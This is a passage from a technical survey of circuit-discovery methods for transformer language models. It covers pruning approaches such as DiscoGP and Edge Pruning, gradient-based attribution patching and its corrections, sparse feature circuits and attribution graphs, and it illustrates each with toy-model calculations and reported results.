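Edge Pruning's circuits, like ACDC's, still receive corrupted values through the edges the search removed. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that a circuit should work without these values. Their method, DiscoGP, looks for a standalone circuit by setting everything it removes to zero. In the final version of the paper, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), they call such a circuit a sheaf. They write that for nearly all purposes, "circuits are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves".

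Yu and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to compare the values that pass along each edge on clean and corrupted prompts. For IOI, the average similarity was 0.996 with interchange ablation and 0.943 with mean ablation, compared with 0.597 when they replaced the prompt with an unrelated sentence. They conclude that edges can still carry a lot of information about the task after ablation.

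The ablated edges may not reveal the answer, even if their activations on the corrupted and original prompts are very similar. The two prompts share most of their words, so most of the activation should be the same, and the small part that differs could contain all of the model's information about which name is correct. Interchange ablation is designed to keep the shared part, whereas zero ablation removes it, so the circuit has to rebuild it.

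That extra requirement leads to a different circuit. The IOI circuit that Yu and colleagues found includes every MLP block in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had left those blocks running but did not count them as part of their circuit. Yu and colleagues' circuit also has more attention heads in the early layers than the circuits found with patching, and fewer in the middle and late layers.

DiscoGP can put gates on individual weights as well as edges. Each gate has a trainable number l and gets its value from two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, between 0 and 1:

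s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / T)

where T is a constant that controls how sharply s moves toward 0 or 1. The gate is open if s is above 0.5 and closed otherwise. This on-off rule has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of s instead, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. Unlike Edge Pruning, DiscoGP therefore never runs the model with a gate partly open. With this choice of random noise, the probability that a gate is open is exactly σ(l).

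The loss has three terms:

- **Fidelity:** −Σ log p(ŷ), where ŷ is the full model's answer to a prompt and p(ŷ) is the probability that the circuit gives it.
- **Completeness:** −Σ (1/K) Σₖ log r(yₖ), where r(yₖ) is the probability that the rest of the model gives to the k-th of K possible answers after the circuit is gone.
- **Sparsity:** the average of σ(l) over all weights plus its average over all edges, which is the expected share of open gates of each kind.

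The total is fidelity + λ_c × completeness + λ_s × sparsity.

The completeness term is lowest when the rest of the model gives each possible answer equal probability. If the possible answers are "Mary" and "John", a 50–50 split gives a loss of 0.69 per prompt, while a 90–10 split gives 1.20. This term is a version of the removal test, so it has the same limitation. In the toy model, it doesn't push training to add the backup b to {a, c}.

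The fidelity term also rewards a circuit for being more confident than the full model. On IOI, a circuit that gave the right name a probability of 100% would have a lower fidelity loss than one that matched GPT-2 small's average of 49%. Yu and colleagues preferred this measure to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which also penalizes a circuit for losing unrelated abilities.

On IOI, DiscoGP found a standalone circuit with 2.03% of GPT-2 small's edges and 1.79% of its weights. The circuit picked the right name on every test prompt, and removing it left the rest of the model with 49.2% accuracy, about as good as guessing. On factual questions, such as the capital of Canada, the circuits averaged 93.1% accuracy on the training prompts with 2.91% of the edges. A circuit that ACDC found for IOI scored only 51.6% under zero ablation, though ACDC had not searched for a circuit that could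 work alone.

Removing weights without removing edges gives a circuit that takes little storage but has a graph almost as complicated as the original model's. In Yu and colleagues' IOI experiment, a weight-only method kept 1.87% of the weights, but the circuit still used 93.6% of the components and all of the edges.

The choice of ablation may affect circuit size less than the argument for standalone circuits implies. Yu and colleagues also ran DiscoGP with mean ablation, which supplies more background information, and the IOI circuit kept 2.49% of the edges, slightly more than with zero ablation. But the size depends on the settings for each run, so this comparison doesn't show which ablation method could produce the smaller circuit.

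A circuit that works on its own may not reflect what the original model does. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small model so that it lost its ability to continue repeated sequences. They used each search method to look for a circuit in the scrambled model that matched the original's predictions. Subnetwork Probing made some progress, especially with zero ablation, which suggests that learned masks can construct a behavior that the model doesn't have. DiscoGP has even more freedom to do this because it has a gate for nearly every weight.

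*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP's combination of weight and edge gates to transformers that process sound rather than text.

### What kind of minimality each search can claim

ACDC gives the same circuit each time if the prompts, threshold and visiting order are fixed, but learned masks depend on the random seed. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained Edge Pruning with 12 seeds, the circuits performed about equally well, but most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union (IoU) between 0.5 and 0.7.

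Learned masks can find removals that work only in combination. In the model p − q + r, closing the gates for p and q at the same rate leaves the output unchanged throughout. ACDC can't do this because it has to remove one before the other. Random gates sometimes close p while q is still open, which makes joint removal harder but not impossible.

ACDC guarantees only that removing each edge it kept raised the divergence by at least τ when the algorithm tested that edge. Repeating the process until it removes no more edges would give a locally minimal circuit by that standard. Guaranteeing a subset-minimal circuit, which is a stronger result, would require a fixed limit on the total divergence and a monotonic test.

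Standalone circuits don't seem to meet the second condition, because adding parts to a sufficient circuit can make it worse. Yu and colleagues combined circuits for different grammar tasks by keeping every edge and weight from either one. Most combinations worked well on both tasks, but one circuit, which chose between words like "themselves" and "herself", fell from 100% accuracy to 80.3% when they added a circuit for matching words like "this" and "these" with irregular nouns.

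Learning a mask is more ambitious than removing connections by trial, because the loss includes the total number of open gates, so the best possible solution would be the smallest circuit for its level of fidelity. But gradient descent can reach a worse solution, and rounding the gates can remove something the circuit needs or keep something it doesn't, so the result might not even be locally minimal.

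Researchers could fix this last problem with little computation by running one-at-a-time removal on the finished circuit. For the smaller CodeLlama-13B circuit, one pass would take 1,041 tests instead of 3.87 million.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran a related check on GPT-2 small. They removed each edge in a circuit, first from the circuit and then from the full model, and compared the effects. Every edge that was important in the model was also important in the circuit. Removing some edges had no effect in the model but a small effect in the circuit, possibly because the search had removed their backups.

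### Faster and more stable versions

Makou and colleagues address the instability of ACDC, arguing that when several edges can do the same job, small differences in the prompts can determine which one the algorithm keeps. They run the search several times and keep only the edges that appear in most runs. This filters out accidental choices, but it can also remove something essential. In the toy model, if half the runs end at {a, c} and half at {b, c}, only c appears in a majority, and c alone is not sufficient, so researchers need to test the combined circuit again.

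Other variants change which parts of the model have gates. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a method that removes nodes instead of edges and uses patching instead of zero ablation. It puts gates on components ranging from whole blocks to individual neurons, with a separate sparsity penalty for each level, so one training run can remove a whole block where possible and single neurons elsewhere.

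*APP* (Accelerated Path Patching, 2025) speeds up the kind of analysis that Wang and colleagues did by hand. It first prunes the model for the task, which leaves fewer components to examine with path patching.

Running a quick estimate before a slower search can also save time. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, used gradients to estimate a score for each edge's importance and discarded only the edges with very low scores. They then ran Edge Pruning on the rest, using the scores to set the gates' starting values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this cut the search time from 2,921 seconds to 1,579, with almost the same KL divergence (0.188, compared with 0.190 for Edge Pruning alone).

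The generous cutoff matters because some components look unimportant individually. When Gu and colleagues used the gradient scores alone to select a small circuit, they lost some of the four S-inhibition heads, but the combined method kept them all. They tested the combined method only on this task and model, and had not yet worked out how best to set the cutoff.

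## Estimating every component's effect from gradients

ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests, and Edge Pruning runs it for each training step. Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the separate effect of ablating each component from two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Researchers have since measured how far these estimates are from the true effects and developed several ways to correct them.

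### A straight-line estimate

Suppose that a component's output is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, and that M is the metric. Exact activation patching measures the effect, M(a′) − M(a), directly. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient ∂M/∂a, the rate at which the metric changes as the component's output changes. If the metric followed a straight line from the clean value onward, the effect would be

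M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. For example, if a component's output falls from 3 to 1 and the metric rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in output, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1. Real components output vectors, so the product is a dot product.

One forward pass on the clean prompt gives every component's a, and another on the corrupted prompt gives every a′. A single backward pass then gives all the gradients, because backpropagation computes the gradient at each component as it works from the output back to the input. Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, since each replacement changes the later computation differently. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, so patching them all exactly would take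 2.7 billion forward passes.

### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from component u to component v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs. The same difference in outputs applies to every edge leaving u, and the same gradient applies to every edge entering v. After the three passes, each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges therefore needs only one dot product. EAP then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

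Syed and colleagues compared these scores with exact patching on the small model that completes Python documentation. A straight-line fit between the two sets of scores explained only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the true effects. For one edge, ablation slightly raised the logit difference, but EAP predicted a much larger rise because the metric rose steeply at first as the edge's value moved toward the corrupted one, then leveled off.

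Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Rough scores can be enough to recover a circuit if the important edges still rank near the top.

EAP can't use KL divergence from the intact model as its metric. On the clean run, that divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as logit difference instead.

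### Averaging the gradient along a path

In the toy model, min(1, a + b) × c, all components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in a or b doesn't affect the output and both have a gradient of 0. A change in c changes the output by the same amount, so c has a gradient of 1. In magnitude, the scores are 0 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c.

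These exactly match the effects of noising each component alone, but a circuit containing only c fails.

Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which borrows a method called integrated gradients from research on which inputs matter to a classifier. It runs the model on blends of the corrupted and clean prompts and averages the gradients. If x and x′ are the clean and corrupted input embeddings (the initial token vectors), the score of an edge is

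(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∫₀¹ g(α) dα

where g(α) is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on x′ + α(x − x′). In practice, Hanna and colleagues replace the integral with an average over m steps:

(1/m) × [g(1/m) + g(2/m) + … + g(1)].

With m = 1, this is ordinary EAP. They chose m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP but still far faster than patching each edge. The method also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is generally nonzero on the blended prompts.

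In the toy model, suppose a, b and c all equal α as the input moves along the path. When α is below ½, a + b is below the cap, so the gradient is α for a and b, and 2α for c. When α is above ½, the gradient is 0 for a and b, and 1 for c. Integrating gives ⅛ each for a and b, and ¼ + ½ = ¾ for c.

| Method | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, exact integral | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1 |
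| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Average of the gradients at the two ends | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The exact scores add up to 1, the full change in the output. Integrated gradients always add up to the full change when the quantities being scored move in a straight line. In a deep network, the input embeddings move in a straight line but later activations follow curves, so EAP-IG's edge scores may not add up to the full change.

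The estimate in the last row of the table fails because the corrupted point is no more informative than the clean one. When every component is at 0, changing any single one has no effect. On GPT-2 small, however, Hanna and colleagues found that averaging the gradients at the two ends worked almost as well as EAP-IG, which did better on only one of their six tasks, subject–verb agreement.

They also scored every edge by exact patching. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores, and EAP's had a lower correlation. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and over all edges its ranking matched the exact ranking less well than EAP's did. Its advantage was among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

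On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP-IG ranked that edge highly. On IOI with logit difference, both methods' circuits leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared the methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's answer toward it. They measured faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and took the area under the curve, where 1 is the best possible score. EAP-IG scored between 0.915 and 0.971 and beat EAP in seven of eight comparisons. Scoring whole components gave at most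 0.714, partly because the graph is coarser: keeping a component keeps all its connections.

### Saturation and cancellation

The zero scores for a and b are an example of saturation, where the gradient is zero at the clean point even though a larger change would affect the output. In the toy model, that larger change has to involve two components. In a transformer, saturation can also make the estimate wrong for a single component.

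Kramár and colleagues trace many such errors to attention. A head scores the key at each position against its query, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, σ, that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the weight is σ(score), where the score is measured relative to the other keys and is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight then falls by 0.88, from 0.9997 to 0.12. But the slope at the clean point is only 0.0003, so the straight-line estimate predicts a fall of about 0.003.

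Gradient estimates can also be inaccurate when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, one-twentieth of the true value.

Both problems can produce false negatives, which are important components with low scores. These are more serious than false positives. A researcher can check the highest-scoring components with exact patching and discard any that don't matter, but finding a missed component could require checking all the rest.

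### AtP*

AtP*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, makes two changes to attribution patching. One is for queries and keys, where it recalculates the attention weights exactly with the corrupted value, then multiplies the change in those weights by their gradient. This avoids approximating the softmax as linear, and doing it for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

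The other change, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example above, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, so the component no longer looks unimportant. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves the number of backward passes.

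To test the method, Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including those used to check each candidate exactly. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching needed far fewer passes than every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components. AtP* reduced the number of passes needed to find the last few components that plain attribution patching missed. Most of the improvement on attention came from recalculating the softmax.

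GradDrop helped most with a few neurons. Of the three worst misses it corrected, two were neurons whose direct effects were more than five times their total effects, as expected if their direct and indirect effects cancel. It helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another.

AtP* can still miss components. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose patching random subsets of the low-scoring components and using the results to set a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect. The calculation assumes that component effects roughly add up, which is not true of redundant components.

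### Relevance propagation

Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It replaces the gradient with a score that is passed backward through the network, using rules that keep its total the same from layer to layer. RelP needs only one backward pass.

In the toy model, one such rule could split the output of 1 equally between the two factors, then split the first factor's share equally between a and b. This gives ¼ each to a and b and ½ to c. EAP-IG's scores also add up to 1 but are different, so preserving the total doesn't determine the individual scores.

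The two methods disagree in language models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average rank correlation of 0.36 between the two methods' scores for components on the same prompt. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average of 0.56, so the choice of scoring method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Since both methods are meant to identify the most important components, at least one of them must often rank components badly.

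### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the error of attribution patching from the next term in the Taylor series. If δ = a′ − a, then

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. The term δᵀHδ measures how much the metric curves as the component changes. Zhang and Wang add half of it to the original estimate. They don't need to build the whole matrix, because a second backward pass can compute Hδ directly.

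They find that most of the curvature comes from the part of the network after the component. In three models, this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They argue that this is why fixing a single step, as AtP* does with the softmax, leaves much of the error.

When δ is large, the correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang divide the change into K smaller steps and correct each one, which in theory reduces the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². They tested 14 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows the results for four of the 14 combinations.

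| Model and task | Attribution patching | Single correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual questions | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The single correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, all except Pythia-410M on IOI. On factual questions, the error stayed above 30% in every model even with five steps. Integrating the gradient along each head's own path gave almost the same errors on the smaller models. Both methods should approach the true effect with more steps, so either these tasks need many more steps or something other than curvature is causing the error.

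A correction can matter for a component near the cutoff. In GPT-2, one duplicate token head ranked 7th by its true effect on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised the head to 12th. Without the correction, a search that kept the top 20 heads would have missed it.

The method's usefulness is limited because it takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, whereas exact patching takes one forward pass for each component and leaves no error. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components that a reliability score flags, but that score is |δᵀHδ| divided by twice the size of the estimate, so computing it already requires the correction term. Exact patching looks like the better choice for a short list of suspicious heads.

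### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

A later method, Guided-AP, does use exact patching. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that on a single prompt, the errors in many components' estimates have the same sign. Guided-AP patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the unmeasured components. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

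With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the researchers used the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimated effects. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18% lower. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so the improvement was mostly in the estimates of smaller effects.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual questions in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on IOI in one of them. The researchers had measured components only when their estimated effects were large, and the prompts where this happened may not have been typical for those components.

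### Scoring without corrupted prompts

Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, ranks components without corrupted prompts. The researcher writes several paraphrases of each example and computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. Averaging over the paraphrases reduces the influence of wording. SCA then works in three steps:

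1. Group the gradients by layer, with attention heads and MLP weights in separate blocks.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to keep the directions that account for 95% of the variation in each block.
3. Multiply a block-wide measure of how consistently the gradients point the same way by each component's share of those directions.

SCA matched or beat the EAP methods on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The test measured whether the behavior was damaged when the top-ranked components were replaced with corrupted values and the others were left running, so it still used corrupted prompts. SCA's score does not estimate the effect of patching, so a component could have a large, consistent weight gradient even if replacing its output would change little. Exact patching could reveal such cases.

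### Checking scores against every true effect

Researchers can best judge these scores in a network small enough that they can measure every component's effect. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) did this with flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the fly's neurons. Dhawan ablated each of the model's 604 connection types in ten trained versions and measured the effect on two behaviors: detecting the direction of a moving striped pattern, and reporting reversed motion when the stripes' contrast flips as they move.

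The table gives the average rank correlation between the estimated and true effects, where 1 means both rank all the connections in the same order. For mean ablation, Dhawan took the averages from other stimuli.

| Method | Ablation used for the score | Ablation used for the true effect | Ordinary motion | Reversed motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| EAP | Zero | Mean | 0.19 | 0.06 |
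| EAP | Mean | Mean | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Mean | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | Mean | 0.57 | 0.39 |

EAP ranked the connections well when it estimated the effect of the same ablation that the test used, and badly otherwise. The choice of ablation matters because EAP multiplies the gradient by the change that the ablation makes. If a connection carries a signal of 5 and its average is 4.9, zero ablation changes the signal by −5 and mean ablation changes it by only −0.1. With a gradient of 1, these changes are also the estimated effects.

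The mismatch mattered less for finding the most important connections. Dhawan found that a random connection from the true top 20 scored higher than a random one from outside it more than 91% of the time, whichever ablation the scores were computed for. But even the best version of EAP placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

EAP was more accurate than integrated gradients here, although EAP-IG usually finds better circuits in language models. Dhawan's integrated gradients changed all the connections together, but the true effects were measured by changing one at a time. The same difference gives a and b their nonzero scores in the toy model. So a method can be less accurate at predicting the effects of single ablations and still be more useful for finding a set that works together. The result may not carry over to transformers in detail, since flyvis is much smaller and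 has no attention heads.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the top n edges, but those edges may not connect. Suppose that a model has these four edges:

- input → A, with a score of 5
- A → B, with a score of 1
- input → B, with a score of 2
- B → output, with a score of 4

The top two edges are input → A and B → output. They don't connect the input to the output, so the circuit does nothing. In practice, when Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges for subject–verb agreement, nothing was left.

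Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backward from the output. At each step, their greedy algorithm considers only the edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, and adds the one with the largest absolute score. In the example, it adds B → output, then chooses input → B over A → B, which gives a working path with two edges. Every component it adds can reach the output, but some may lack a connection from the input, so the circuit still needs pruning. They found that this method produced more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges. They suspect that finding the connected circuit with the highest total score is NP-hard.

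Owusu and colleagues take the top-ranked edges and keep only those that remain connected. This is simpler, but the final circuit can be smaller than the researcher intended.

Researchers also have to decide whether to select edges by signed or absolute score. Choosing only edges that help the behavior gives a circuit that performs the task better, but leaves out parts such as the negative name mover heads. Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores to keep such parts.

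Another choice is whether to take the absolute value before or after averaging over prompts. If an edge's estimated effect is +2 on one prompt and −2 on another, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 2. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first so that an edge like this doesn't look unimportant.

### Why scores can't certify a circuit

Even perfect scores for single components don't determine which sets are sufficient. A model that outputs c and ignores a and b has the same gradients at the clean point as the toy model, and noising one component at a time has the same effects in both. But {c} is sufficient in that model and not in the toy model, so no rule that uses only these scores can be right for both.

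EAP-IG can distinguish these two models, but the same argument works with a different pair. The model ⅛a + ⅛b + ¾c has the same EAP-IG scores as the toy model and the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts. Its smaller circuits behave differently:

| Circuit | Output of the toy model | Output of ⅛a + ⅛b + ¾c |
|---|---|---|
| {c} | 0 | 0.75 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 0.875 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.3, the smallest sufficient circuit in the second model is {c}, while in the toy model it is {a, c} or {b, c}. Adding up the scores correctly predicts every output in the second model, because each component contributes a fixed amount. In the toy model, adding them up predicts 0.75 for {c}, but {c} outputs 0.

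Estimates of single effects don't capture how components interact. Zhang and Wang note that patching several components together adds a second-order term for each pair, and their correction doesn't include these terms. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and larger groups can interact too. Guided-AP has the same limitation, and Zhang and colleagues caution that even if it estimates single effects accurately, the resulting circuit may not be faithful.

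Dhawan's experiment shows how large this problem can be in a trained network. He ranked the connections by their exact individual effects and kept as many as the model needed to reproduce its behavior on at least six of eight video clips, setting the rest to zero. The median was 320 of the 604 connections. Ranking by EAP required all 604. Ranking by integrated gradients also gave a median of 320, so using the exact effects instead did not make the circuits any smaller.

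A different ablation made very small circuits appear sufficient. When Dhawan replaced each missing signal with its average on the same video, a greedy search found circuits that passed the test in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those circuits contained a path from the model's light-sensing cells to the part that reads out motion. The others passed because the average signals already contained information about the video.

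Researchers therefore have to test any circuit they choose from scores by running it with everything else ablated. Hanna and colleagues do this at a series of sizes, from 30 edges up to 1,000 or 2,000, looking for a small circuit that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. This can show that a circuit is sufficient, but the smallest one that passes is only the smallest in that series. A circuit that skips a highly ranked edge and includes a lower-ranked one might be smaller, but the series would not include it.

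## Searching among learned features instead of heads and neurons

The searches described so far choose among parts built into the model, such as attention heads, neurons and the edges between them. Even a very small set of these parts can be hard to understand, because one part may do several unrelated jobs. If a neuron activates on French text, dates and closing brackets, a reader who finds it in a circuit still doesn't know which of those jobs matters for the behavior.

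*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) attributes much of this problem to superposition. A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts. Researchers try to undo this mixing by training a second network to rewrite the model's activations as more interpretable units, called features. They then search for a circuit among the features.

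### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each vᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features fail to capture. Training penalizes both the error and the number or strength of active features, so nearly all the fᵢ are zero on any one input. The full list of directions is called a dictionary, and it is usually much larger than the activation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 features for every dimension.

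A transcoder uses features in a similar way, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore replace the block's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation the model has already computed.

Features give the search far more candidates than heads do, but few of them matter on any one prompt. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks and 239,616 MLP neurons. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied SAEs to this model, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had different activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The rest automatically score zero.

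### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues searched for circuits made of SAE features in Pythia-70M. The task was subject–verb agreement, with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their method has five steps:

1. Insert SAEs at the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Keep each error term as a node in the graph, so that the model's output doesn't change.
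2. Run both prompts and record the value of every feature and error term.
3. Estimate the effect of patching each one, using gradients averaged over ten points between its two values.
4. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect is larger than a threshold, whatever its sign. Do the same for edges, with a separate threshold.
5. Test the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. Then ablate the circuit instead, and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

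Raising the threshold gives a smaller circuit. The tests left out the earliest layers, where components tend to respond to specific words that might not appear in new prompts.

Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

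In 2024 these counts were strong evidence for features, but the real difference is smaller than the counts imply. An error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector that can carry any information the features missed. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The paper also uses "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream.

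Arora and colleagues later used only MLP neurons and scored them with relevance patching. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), their circuits for subject–verb agreement were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron.

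A circuit small enough to interpret may be far from sufficient to produce the model's behavior. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, so they could label each one. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21.

Readable features can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender always matched profession. They then ablated the features in the classifier's circuit that a person judged to be about gender, and its accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

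### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for explaining a model's output on a single prompt. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace a chain of similar features that pass the same information from layer to layer.

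Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder gives what they call a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

- They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position.
- They freeze the attention patterns, along with the scaling factors that normalize activations, at their values in the original run.

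The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the input it was built for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

Freezing these values also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature s has activation aₛ, and w is the total weight of all the direct paths from s to feature t, the edge between them has the value

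aₛ × w.

The edges into a feature sum to its total input (apart from constants), which determines whether the feature becomes active. The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, then rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
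2. Add up the influence along paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
3. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, and keep the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total.
4. Prune the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of their influence.

Suppose an output gets 70% of its input from feature P and 30% from feature Q. P gets 80% of its input from a prompt token and 20% from an error node, while Q gets half from each.

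| Node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|
| Prompt token | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 |
| P | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.30 |
| Error node | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29 |

The token and P account for 70.5% of the total of 2, and adding Q would bring the share to 85.5%. Pruning with a limit of 80% therefore keeps the token and P and removes Q and the error node.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens, which is 0.71 here. The completeness score instead takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from an error node, and averages these shares, giving influential nodes more weight. In the example, it is

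(1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.855.

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit to paths that start at an error node but pass through features.

After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors too. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
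|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Why a pruned graph is not a minimal sufficient set

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes but never runs the model with the others ablated. Like other methods that rank components individually, it can therefore drop a node the behavior depends on or keep several that could replace one another.

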